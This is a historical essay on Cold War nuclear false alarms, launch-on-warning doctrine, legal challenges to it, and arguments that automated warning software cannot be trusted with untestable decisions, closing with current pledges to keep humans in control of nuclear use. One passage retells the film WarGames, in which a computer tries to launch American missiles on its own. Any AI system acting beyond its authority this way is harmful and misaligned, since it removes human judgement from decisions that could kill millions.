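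### Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow, where officers checked satellite warnings before forwarding them. The computer reported one American launch, then four more. Petrov believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack. In the words of *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), he decided that "nobody starts a war with just five missiles". He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

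Petrov also doubted the warning because the ground radars showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains, and he did not trust the satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time adjusting the warning system's software, and the Soviet military had put the system into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, so that reflected sunlight would be absorbed on its long path through the atmosphere. But high clouds sit above much of the atmosphere, so the light they reflect passes through less of it. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. This explanation is a reconstruction from orbits and geometry,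 but it fits with the Soviet Union's apparent decision to start using an additional satellite the next year, which viewed the same fields from a different direction.

Nobody in the American debate of the 1980s could use this case, because the story came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Borning tried to find out whether Soviet systems had suffered similar failures but could not. The story reached a wide American readership in February 1999, when David Hoffman published an interview with Petrov in the Washington Post. The details of what Petrov thought and did come mostly from Petrov himself, years afterwards. There is no particular reason to disbelieve him, and a semi-official Russian history also mentions the alarm, though it gives the month as July.

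The popular claim that Petrov prevented a war is much weaker. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) repeats it, crediting "only a doubting overnight officer" with stopping a retaliatory launch. But there were at least three levels of command above him, any of which could have rejected the warning. Soviet forces also appear to have planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov still made the right decision under pressure, without knowing what would happen if he was wrong.

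His reasoning also depended on the fault producing an implausible attack. It would not have helped at Cheyenne Mountain in 1979, where the false warning of 1,400 missiles looked just like the massive strike he expected at the start of a real war. The American officers could tell that something was wrong only because the sensor displays were blank.

### The official reassurance

Brown took reassurance from the first big alarm, telling Carter that the design of the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". In June 1980 he made the same point in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), which advised on what to say in public. It said the country needed a partly automated warning system because missiles flew so fast, and that the system would sometimes produce misleading indications. People would catch the errors, he wrote, and there was "no chance that any irretrievable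 actions would be taken". Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, gave the Soviet ambassador the same answer. Hart and Goldwater conceded that "we are dependent on computers" but said that "we are not controlled by them", and they agreed that the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

In private Brown was more worried. He had written to Carter on 7 June that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", and that the Pentagon should make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". He still trusted the people, as he had said in public, but he was relying on them to make up for computers he trusted less and less. GAO concluded that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

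The senators also questioned whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data, because they had noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers established that the data were false. Critics of automation tended to overlook this concern. Brown also feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a true one. Learning to distrust the display makes a person less likely to act on an error from a faulty chip, but more likely to dismiss a real attack.

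The 1983 film *WarGames* dramatized the problem. Some missile officers refuse to turn their keys during a drill that they believe is real, so officials replace the crews with a computer. A teenager breaks into it by telephone, thinks he has found a game, and starts a simulated war that appears on NORAD's screens as a Soviet attack. The general in charge is preparing to retaliate when the program's designer persuades him to wait and see whether the missiles land. None do, but the computer then tries to launch the American missiles by itself.

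The film supports Brown's reassurance up to that last step, because a person looks past the display and stops the war. The danger comes from officials who have removed people from a later step because people were unreliable. Brown's statements described how the system worked in 1980 and did not rule out such a change in the future. According to the historian Michael Warner, quoted by Gizmodo, the film adapted the 1979 alarm, and President Reagan was impressed enough to raise its plot in a meeting with members of Congress and the Army's chief of staff. The same summer, a group of Milwaukee teenagers who called themselves the 414s, after their area code, got into some unclassified military networks.

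### Would it have worked in a crisis?

The evidence for the official view is strong but limited. In every known alarm, people rejected the warning before anyone ordered an attack, and Borning himself thought that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. He gave much of the credit to human judgment, and some to procedures that allowed time for that judgment and required confirmation from a second kind of sensor. The officers who overruled the computers in 1979 and 1980 could check satellite and radar data, which contradicted the display.

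Borning objected that these false warnings had come in fairly calm times. An officer who sees 2,020 missiles on a screen when there is no crisis has good reason to doubt the warning. During a conventional war or a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, the same officer would be less ready to blame the computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* makes this point about November 1979, when low tension encouraged scepticism from the start.

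"Calm" needs some qualification, since by June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and its relations with Washington were bad. Petrov's alarm came only three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and he still correctly judged it false. That is some evidence, which Borning didn't have, that people can think clearly in tense periods. But neither alarm came during a direct military confrontation, with both sides' forces already on high alert and waiting for the other to strike.

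Such a confrontation would also change the evidence officers saw. Suppose that a bad chip leads American bomber crews to start their engines. The Soviet military notices and sends its own crews and submarines to their stations as a precaution. American sensors and intelligence officers then detect these real preparations. An American officer who had doubted the first warning now has what looks like independent confirmation, although the Soviet move was only a response to the American one. Each side could act sensibly at every step and war could still result. Borning therefore treated the two countries' forces as a single system, which became more tightly coupled as tension rose. He compared the danger to the mobilisations of 1914. Odom made a similar comparison from inside the White House in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, where he told Brzezinski that the American war plan,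 like the German and Russian plans of 1914, could not be reversed once it had begun.

Borning's main example of unrelated events combining comes from the political scientist Paul Bracken. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combination might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans. The fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Arriving together during the two crises, reports that were each easy to explain had looked like the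 start of a war.

According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the false alarms would have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States, which prompted one of the four Threat Assessment Conferences. If the chip had failed that day instead of eleven weeks later, officers checking the display against the sensors would have found real launches.

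The evidence for a chain of alerts is weaker. Pentagon officials detected no rise in Soviet readiness after 3 June 1980. But when a reporter asked Thomas Ross, an assistant secretary of defense, whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, Ross replied, "I'm going to duck that question". Another official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Five days after the November 1979 alarm, Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the concern was reasonable and complained of "complacency" in Washington about false alerts. Brezhnev may have read about the alarm in the American press, so his message doesn't show that Soviet sensors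 had detected the American precautions.

Better evidence came out decades later. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer. Drawing on American intelligence records, Jones and Hoffman reported in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union responded by putting fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs aboard. A declassified American review concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently" put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The alert followed an exercise rather than a computer fault, and it did not lead to war, but it shows that one side could raise its nuclear alert in response to something the other had not meant as a threat. This is the step in Borning's argument that Ross had declined to discuss.

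## Should missiles be launched on a computer's warning?

Commanders can recall bombers after a false alarm, but not ballistic missiles. Eisenhower's National Security Council planners noticed this when the United States was only beginning to build such missiles, and thought it "questionable" that American doctrine would ever allow their launch solely on information from a warning system. The nuclear war plan nevertheless included that option by 1979, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published the planners' study among its documents on launch on warning.

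Officials often called launch on warning "launch under attack". Some writers used the second phrase only for a launch after stronger confirmation, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as firing after an attack is detected and before the first warhead arrives.

### Why the silos became vulnerable

The American land-based missiles stood in silos, underground concrete shafts built to survive a nuclear explosion some distance away, so an attacker's accuracy mattered a great deal. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should fall. Borning gave a radius of 1,400 metres for an older Soviet missile and 350 metres for a newer one. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its energy, so a warhead that lands a quarter of the distance away can do the same damage to a silo with one sixty-fourth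 of the energy.

Putting several warheads on each missile made the silos more attractive targets. A speaker interviewed by the Boston broadcaster WGBH explained the arithmetic that worried Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator and one of the best-known alarmists about the silos. If Soviet planners needed two warheads to be sure of destroying a Minuteman missile, which carried three, they would destroy one more warhead than they used. Against the new MX missile, which carried ten, they would destroy eight more than they used. The speaker thought Nitze's charts left out the several hundred missiles on American submarines, which would survive a Soviet strike on the silos.

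That was a good objection, but American doctrine required bombers, submarines and land-based missiles each to be able to retaliate. In April 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, reported on where to put the new MX missile. The Reagan administration then gave up looking for a safer kind of base and proposed existing Minuteman silos, where the MX would be as exposed as the Minuteman. Launch on warning could protect the missiles without new construction, because if they left in time, the Soviet warheads would explode on empty silos.

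The missiles would have had to leave before Soviet warheads arrived in the thirtieth minute of an attack. RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles could be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, so the president would have had to decide by the twenty-third minute. If officers waited for the radars to confirm the attack in the fifteenth minute, they would have eight minutes to explain it and get an answer. A study by the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes just to transmit, decode and carry out the order, which meant the president would have had to decide at about the moment the radars first detected anything. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later a critic of launching on warning, said this figure was out of date and that a launch took three minutes at most.

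The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its warheads on land and had more reason to worry. In late 1983 NATO began to deploy the American Pershing II missile in West Germany. As it descended, the missile compared radar images of the ground with a stored map. It reportedly landed within about 30 metres of its target, 12 minutes or less after launch. American submarines in the Arctic had been able to strike the Soviet Union since the 1960s, but less accurately. A short flight time is most dangerous to silos and command bunkers when the warhead is accurate enough to hit them. Specialists disagreed about whether the Pershing II could reach the command centres around Moscow.

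Soviet officials threatened to adopt launch on warning in response. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, categorically denied in March 1983 that they were adopting it. He later announced that more Soviet missile submarines were patrolling off the American coasts. Borning thought these patrols were dangerous too, because they shortened the American warning time.

### A threat meant never to be carried out

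Supporters of launch on warning mostly defended it as a deterrent. In 1970 Harold Brown, later secretary of defense during the false alarms, argued that a Soviet attack on the silos would be "relatively risky and unattractive" if the missiles might be gone when the warheads arrived. Soviet planners only had to think that an American president might launch, even if no president wanted to. As secretary, Brown supported adding the option to the war plan.

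Some officials still thought launching on warning was too risky. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, reportedly told a general that the country would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. Nitze, despite his worry about the silos, called the doctrine "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis, but he conceded that the country might "be forced" into it.

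William Odom, the White House aide who took the telephone calls about the false alarms, wanted the option cancelled and made a different case against it in a 1979 memorandum. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. He also doubted that a launch would achieve much even if the warning was true, because the American missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos" and their explosions could destroy other American warheads arriving later.

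His second point was strong, because Soviet commanders would have kept some missiles back but would hardly have left them in their silos to be hit. In an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, published by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting (1987), the physicist Richard Garwin said that a Soviet Union that had struck first would certainly have put its remaining missiles on launch under attack. Those missiles would be gone before the American ones landed. A prompt American launch could therefore punish an attacker but not disarm it, and the punishment did not have to be immediate.

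### Garwin's fifty missiles

Garwin, however, wanted the United States to build a system for launching under attack and to switch it on only if its submarines became vulnerable. He had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and advised the government for decades, and in the winter of 1979–80 he published the most careful proposal for launching under attack safely.

In Garwin's proposed system, several infrared satellites would detect a mass launch. The president, or a lawful successor, would judge only whether a massive attack was really under way, because planners would have settled the response beforehand. If so, about 50 Minuteman missiles would be launched unarmed, and a second coded command would arm them in flight. Garwin also considered launching them armed, with or without a command that could disarm them, but saw the advantage of launching them unarmed. If the warning turned out to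 be false, the country would not have fired live warheads or used up its whole land-based force.

A person was in the loop, since no missile would leave the ground until somebody confirmed the attack. But that person had only a few minutes to answer one question from one kind of evidence. A critic inside the Carter administration objected that the president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

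Garwin also calculated the risk of an accidental launch. Suppose that a missile fires on receiving a secret code of 20 digits. There are 10²⁰ such codes. Lightning or electrical noise might occasionally produce something the receiver takes for a code, and Garwin expected this less than once a year, but to be generous he assumed 1,000 random codes a minute. That makes about 526 million a year, so the chance that one of them is right in any given year is

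526,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 190 billion.

In Garwin's terms, this would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. His design needed two codes, one to arm the warhead and another to fire the missile, which would make the chance far smaller.

Borning accepted the arithmetic "in a narrow sense" but called it "most misleading", because it counted random codes and ignored everything else that might go wrong. That seems right. A false warning that convinced the president was a greater danger than noise that happened to match a code. The president would then send the correct code, and the odds of a random match would be irrelevant. A fault like the one that showed 2,020 missiles on the Strategic Air Command's screens would affect Garwin's system before any code was sent.

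Computers in the missiles could also fail. On 10 January 1984, a guidance computer in a Minuteman III malfunctioned, and its operators received a message that the missile was starting its launch sequence by itself. According to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, security forces hurried to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been any real risk, but the Air Force already had a procedure for parking the truck there, presumably because someone had thought such a launch was possible.

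Borning also objected that Garwin would have relied on infrared satellites alone, giving up the rule that a second kind of sensor must confirm an attack. Several satellites protect against a fault in one of them, but they may all respond to the same misleading source of heat. Sunlit clouds probably caused Petrov's alarm by fooling an infrared satellite, though a second satellite looking from another angle might not have seen the same thing.

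The other complaint was that Soviet radars would detect 50 approaching missiles but could not tell that the warheads were unarmed. Garwin's precaution works only if the Soviet Union waits to see whether they explode. If it has also adopted launch on warning, it won't wait, and the unarmed American missiles will start a war.

Garwin deserves some credit that Borning did not give him. He took false warnings seriously enough to design around them, and requiring a *massive* attack would have ruled out a launch in reply to a few stray missiles. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had raised that case in 1969. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* recounts that York considered the policy technically workable but feared it would answer a small or accidental Soviet attack with full retaliation, which would be a disaster even though the sensors were correct.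 Garwin's plan handled that case fairly well, but it did not deal well with a convincing false alarm.

### What officials said and what crews practised

In public, the government would neither adopt launch on warning nor rule it out. In May 1983, Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the MX missile before a Senate committee. They repeatedly said the missiles would be vulnerable in the old silos "only if we ride out the attack", and Vessey added that the Soviets had no assurance that the United States would do so. When senators asked whether this meant the country was moving towards launch under attack, both men refused to say.

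Reagan had set an ambiguous policy on launch on warning in a secret directive. The United States would not rely on it in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command was more open, testifying that launch on warning was "an option we have and must maintain", useful because the enemy could not be certain that the United States would not use it.

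Blair told Congress that launch on warning was more than an option a president could take or leave. "At present, we are operationally geared for launch on warning," he testified, explaining that the military had little confidence that it could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He thought the warning system tolerated faults fairly well, but not well enough to justify relying on it so heavily. Blair later recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times during his two years in the missile fields.

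Ellis and Blair can both be right. The president remained legally free to wait, but if the command posts and telephone lines would not survive the first explosions, a president who waited might be unable to order anything afterwards, and all the president's advisers would know it. Carter, the physicist, said a launch under attack would need almost perfect confidence in the sensors, qualified leaders available at the moment of attack, and very fast communications. In 1970 a Pentagon review panel doubted that any president could be sure an attack was in progress before confirmation that warheads had exploded.

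Borning expected the military to activate launch on warning only during a crisis, since nobody would want it running in normal times. He saw this as an admission that the warning system was not fully reliable. It would also mean turning on a doubtful system when mistakes were most likely and officers were most inclined to believe them.

In *Launch under Attack* (1984), John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, called the pressure to adopt the policy a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. Borning took a similar view. As long as a country regards missiles in fixed silos as essential, and its opponent keeps building faster and more accurate weapons to destroy them, people will keep proposing to launch them sooner. Better computers would make that proposal more tempting without removing the reason for it.

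### Clifford Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, tried to have a court declare launch on warning unconstitutional. He filed his first suit against Weinberger in 1984 and had the support of CPSR, the group that had attacked DARPA's plan for battlefield computers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Johnson argued that launch on warning took the decision from both, because Congress could not meet in time and the president would have so few minutes that the computers would in effect decide.

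The district court dismissed the suit as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Johnson appealed, and three judges heard the case in San Francisco in July 1985. In the transcript, published as the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger* (1985), the government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether a court should be considering launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. Penrose argued that presidents could order military action that was limited in time, and a judge asked whether firing nuclear missiles would count. Penrose thought it would, and the judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

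One judge stated Johnson's theory more clearly than his own lawyer had. If the machinery could launch missiles without any human decision, then installing it was already a decision to fight a nuclear war under certain circumstances, and the president would have made that decision without Congress. Penrose answered that Congress had paid for whatever was being built. The judge did not accept that appropriating money amounted to approval.

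Not every question from the bench favored Johnson. One judge asked whether, around 1940, the president would have had to wait for Congress before sending up fighters against foreign bombers approaching American soil. Penrose said no, and it is hard to disagree, because a president who answers a real attack is defending the country in a war that someone else has begun. Johnson's case therefore depended on false alarms, in which the United States would start a war while believing it was responding to an attack. So his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, limited the claim to peacetime launches of missiles aimed at another country, excluding interceptors of the kind planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative. She also argued that Congress could remedy its own loss of power by voting for the policy, but could not authorize the president to hand the commander in chief's judgement to a computer.

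In November 1985 the court upheld the dismissal on a new ground, without deciding whether she was right. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions about policies that may not exist.

Johnson sued again and lost again. In 1988 Judge Beezer held in *Clifford J. Johnson v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger* that Johnson lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue. The harm he feared was hypothetical, and everyone else faced it too. His interest in the problem as someone who knew computers did not give him standing. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the case raised a political question.

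Other opponents of nuclear deployments were also unsuccessful. British women who had protested against the cruise missile base at Greenham Common sued Reagan in New York, together with two members of Congress. The trial judge dismissed their complaint because he found no standards by which a court could judge the deployment (*Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan*, Second Circuit, 1985).

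These rulings follow ordinary legal doctrine, but they left Johnson in a strange position. Weinberger refused to tell the Senate whether the policy existed, because uncertainty was supposed to deter the Soviet Union. The same uncertainty helped defeat Johnson's first suit. The second failed partly because a nuclear war would hurt too many people for any one of them to sue over it. Beezer advised taking such grievances to the elected branches, where voters could have asked again whether the policy existed.

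### The Soviet dead hand

Soviet planners worried that an American strike might kill the leadership in Moscow before anyone there could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "dead hand". It became operational in 1985. According to *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020), if the system detected a nuclear explosion and could not get a signal from Moscow, it alerted launch officers, who had authority to retaliate without further instructions. They would fire command rockets, which would fly over the missile fields and transmit the launch order by radio.

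Perimeter could not act until the officers did, so it kept a human in the loop, unlike the doomsday machine in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off by itself and which nobody can stop. The evidence for this comes mostly from people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces and talked after the Cold War, including Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who explained the system to Blair and other American researchers. According to these accounts, the Soviet military considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The accounts agree that the officers had to act, but outsiders have not been able to inspect the equipment. Klare cites Russian media reports that Perimeter still exists and now uses some form of artificial intelligence.

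It is less clear how much the crew could have added. In a deep bunker, with no contact with Moscow and sensors registering explosions, they would have had little to check. But Perimeter waited for explosions, while launch on warning does not, so it was less vulnerable to false alarms caused by a failing chip or a bright cloud. It could also have eased the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire early, because they could expect retaliation even if they waited and were killed.

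The United States had its own arrangement in case its leaders were killed. Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* described authority passing down the chain of command as each level stopped responding, from the president to the major commanders and finally to individual crews. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books concluded that destroying the president's nuclear button would set off the same response as pressing it. That made it nearly pointless to kill the president first. It would also have made a war very hard to stop, since the Soviet Union might have had to arrange a ceasefire with five separate American commanders.

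### Waiting a day

To remove the need to hurry, Blair proposed in 1985 a policy of "no immediate second use", under which the United States would wait at least 24 hours after an apparent attack before any nuclear retaliation. That delay would expose any false alarm of the kind that had occurred at NORAD, because by the next day everyone would know whether American cities and bases had been hit. Leaders would also have time to find out who had attacked and how heavily, and to consider what retaliation could still accomplish. Congress might be able to meet, which would answer much of Johnson's complaint.

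A country that waited would lose most of its land-based missiles if the attack was real, but it would still have its submarines. Carter had pointed out that submarines did not depend on fast communications or reliable warning. A country that could count on them had little to gain by launching from the silos in the first half hour.

The harder problem was keeping someone alive and in contact with the submarines for a day. Airborne command posts would need fuel and somewhere to land. Satellites could fail without regular signals from ground stations, which the Soviet Union would have targeted. In one exercise under President Carter, a hypothetical attack on the command network cut the president off from the forces. Blair's policy would have required the government to spend heavily on communications that could survive an attack. Depending on these communications was still better than depending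 on a warning display. If they failed, retaliation might come late or not at all, whereas a mistaken launch could kill millions of people in a country that had not attacked.

No president adopted the delay. As a candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks", and Barack Obama asked for a smaller role for launch under attack. But both left the missiles ready to fire promptly.

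### Present commitments

In a 2019 article, two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, revived the idea of a response fixed in advance. They argued that faster missiles left too little time for the existing command system, and suggested an artificial intelligence "with predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces itself. Garwin's proposal had kept a president to confirm the attack. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre and was one of the technology's strongest advocates there, said his immediate answer to the article was "No. We do not."

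Governments have since publicly made similar refusals. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop, and Britain and France made comparable commitments that year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time American and Chinese leaders had jointly said so. The statement had no means of verification, and Russia was not part of it.

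In December 2024 Congress added a policy to the annual defence act that artificial intelligence must not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. A stricter bill from 2023 would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, also worried that there were "virtually no constraints" on a president who decided to use such a weapon, as he said in a lecture reported in Stanford News' *Drell lecturer calls for updating U.S. nuclear launch approval process*. Requiring a human decision does not address that concern, because one person acting alone meets the requirement.

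The commitments also differ in how much of the process they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. The 2022 review also covered the actions critical to informing the president. Computers already do most of that work and are likely to do more. Klare described Pentagon plans for programs that would merge sensor reports into short summaries and offer commanders a menu of responses. The programs were meant for conventional forces at first, but General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the conventional and nuclear networks "intertwined".

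A president choosing from such a menu would fully satisfy the Lima statement, but the program would already have determined which reports counted as evidence of an attack and which replies were worth considering. The president would have a few minutes to disagree with it. The officers of 1980 could reject the numbers on their screens because the satellite and radar data reached them separately. If a future system merges all the data into one picture, its users may have nothing to check it against.

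## Could software be trusted with a decision that cannot be rehearsed?

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had causes engineers could fix, such as a failing chip and a test that reached the wrong screens. An older alarm bothered computer scientists more, because nothing had broken. On 5 October 1960, a new radar station at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack on the United States. By Borning's account, the warning system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent.

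A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse. The echo from a missile 3,000 kilometres away returns in a fiftieth of a second. The moon's echo takes more than two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. A computer programmed only for nearby objects can match the echo to the wrong pulse and place the moon within missile range. Nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act.

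The officers had more than the warning to consider. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) lists some of their reasons for doubting it: relations with Moscow were not especially tense, the radar was newly installed, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* (Thompson) reports that the Canadian air marshal in command had the warning checked and learned after 15 to 20 minutes that it was false. According to Smith, someone also tried to override the faulty warning, but an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

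### The argument in six steps

Thompson thought there would always be another moonrise, meaning another ordinary event that the designers had forgotten. He, Smith and Borning made overlapping versions of the same argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A computer system acts on its specification, the statement of which situations it must recognise and what it must do in each.
2. If the task is complicated enough, the designers cannot list every situation that matters.
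3. Sooner or later the system will meet a situation missing from the list. It will then follow its instructions and may do the wrong thing.
4. Simulated tests cannot be relied on to expose the omission, because they repeat the designers' assumptions.
5. Use in real conditions could expose it, but for some decisions nobody can create those conditions or tolerate a failure in them.
6. Therefore no test can show that the system is competent to make such a decision alone.

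The conclusion is about confidence. A launch-on-warning computer might handle correctly every situation it ever met, but nobody could know that beforehand.

Thompson was willing to assume perfect hardware and software that did exactly what its specification required. He used a billing program to illustrate what could still go wrong. The program subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the total units used and bills for the rest. A customer who has used nothing since the last bill receives a demand for £0.00. The arithmetic is right, but the designers forgot that someone might use nothing. They apologise and add an exception. Thompson expected that, after some trial and error, such a program would cover most of the situations it was likely to meet, because account balances are simple and unambiguous. Radar echoes and infrared readings are complex and ambiguous, and their meaning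 depends on what else is happening.

The household thermostat, which Thompson also counted as an automatic decision system, passes easily. It measures only temperature, which is almost always all that matters to the decision. But if a hot lamp is left underneath it, the furnace stays off and the house gets cold. For anything much more complicated, Thompson noticed, people start raising "But what if ..." doubts, each about something the specification has left out.

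His other example was the power failure that blacked out New York in 1965. Thompson wrote that the systems controlling the grid had worked exactly as specified, but nobody had foreseen the combination of generator problems that occurred. The systems applied the wrong rules, which caused more unforeseen problems. Thompson measured risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. He still thought automating the grid was probably worth the risk, because a blackout is a great nuisance but kills few people.

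He judged the risk of automatic launch on warning intolerable because the harm would be enormous and the probability of failure was high. The claim about probability seems too strong. If nobody can test a system, its probability of failure is unknown, not necessarily high. But the harm is so large that the probability would have to be tiny for the risk to be tolerable. If a system had one chance in 10,000 each year of launching by mistake, and the resulting war would kill 100 million people, the average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. No one could show that the chance was even that small.

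### What tests can find

A team preparing simulated attacks for the Thule computer in 1959 would have varied the number, speed and direction of the missiles, and might have added some meteors. The team would have included the moon only if someone had thought of it, and that person could have told the designers about it without running a simulation.

This is the weakest step in the argument if it is taken to mean that simulation is useless. Simulations catch many programming mistakes, and a separate team of testers may think of things that the designers did not. Borning accepted that simulation exposes some problems, but he objected that testers try the circumstances they anticipate, while the worst trouble comes from those they don't. A second team will test more circumstances, but no one can say how many are still missing.

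Real use is better at finding omissions. Borning pointed out that routine operation would quickly reveal a failure to account for the moon, since it rises regularly. But the warning system also had to work during a confrontation, with both sides' forces on high alert and officers under great strain. Nobody could stage a series of such confrontations to test the system, so experience would improve it mainly for peacetime conditions.

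The system would also change while people gained experience with it. New weapons require new specifications, and repairs can introduce new errors. Borning quoted an estimate that each correction to a program has a 20 to 50 percent chance of doing so. The space shuttle carried several computers to make it more reliable, but its first launch was delayed because an earlier repair to a timing fault had left a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would start up out of sync.

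### What a proof proves

Some computer scientists hoped to avoid the limits of testing with a mathematical method called program verification. Because a program is a precise set of instructions, one can try to prove, without running it, that it will do what its specification requires for every possible input. In 1985 researchers could do this for programs of up to a few hundred lines.

Smith, the first president of CPSR, accepted that this was useful but objected to the name. He argued that every program depends on a model, a simplified description of part of the world. The computer controlling a traffic light has a model in which vehicles contain a good deal of metal and cross the junction at a certain speed. Cyclists wait a long time at some lights because their bicycles contain too little metal to trigger the detector. Smith had once seen a tractor caught halfway across when the lights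 changed.

A model has to leave things out, or nobody could use it. But a computer that changes a traffic light or launches a missile acts on the world, including the parts the model omits. Verification shows only that the program matches the model. Smith said that nobody had a theory of how to tell whether the model matches the world. The 1960 warning program would have reported the moon as an attack even if someone had proved the program correct.

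Borning suggested calling such a result a "proof of relative consistency", since it shows only that two formal descriptions match. He gave the example of the Gemini V capsule, which came down 100 miles from its intended landing point because a programmer had left out the Earth's motion around the Sun. A proof that the program matched the programmer's description would have been valid but would not have prevented the error.

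It is also hard to say whose intentions a program should satisfy. Smith described a public that wants peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, and a defence department that takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician receives instructions to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four on a particular wire. Verifying the program against those instructions does not show that it achieves what anyone further up the chain wanted.

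Smith saw a trade-off for designers. Leaving people out makes it easier to prove things about a system, because human behaviour is difficult to specify, but it also removes those who might notice that an apparent attack is a false alarm caused by the moon.

### Thompson's paradox

The officers who remembered that Khrushchev was in New York used a fact that normally has nothing to do with interpreting radar echoes. Thompson thought general intelligence differed from a special-purpose program in this ability to use a normally irrelevant fact when it suddenly matters. An expert system can use only the considerations its builders gave it. He concluded that safely automating any complicated task with serious effects on people would require something close to human general intelligence.

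Thompson thought this might be possible in principle. He assumed that a machine could one day match every aspect of human intelligence, but asked how anyone would establish that a particular machine had done so. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, might do for academic purposes, he wrote, but "would you bet your life on it?" A test of whether a machine can cope with the unexpected has to contain something unexpected, and the examiners can include only what they have thought of.

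The narrow systems that engineers could build in 1985 were unfit to act alone. Even if someone later built a system that was fit to do so, no examination could prove it.

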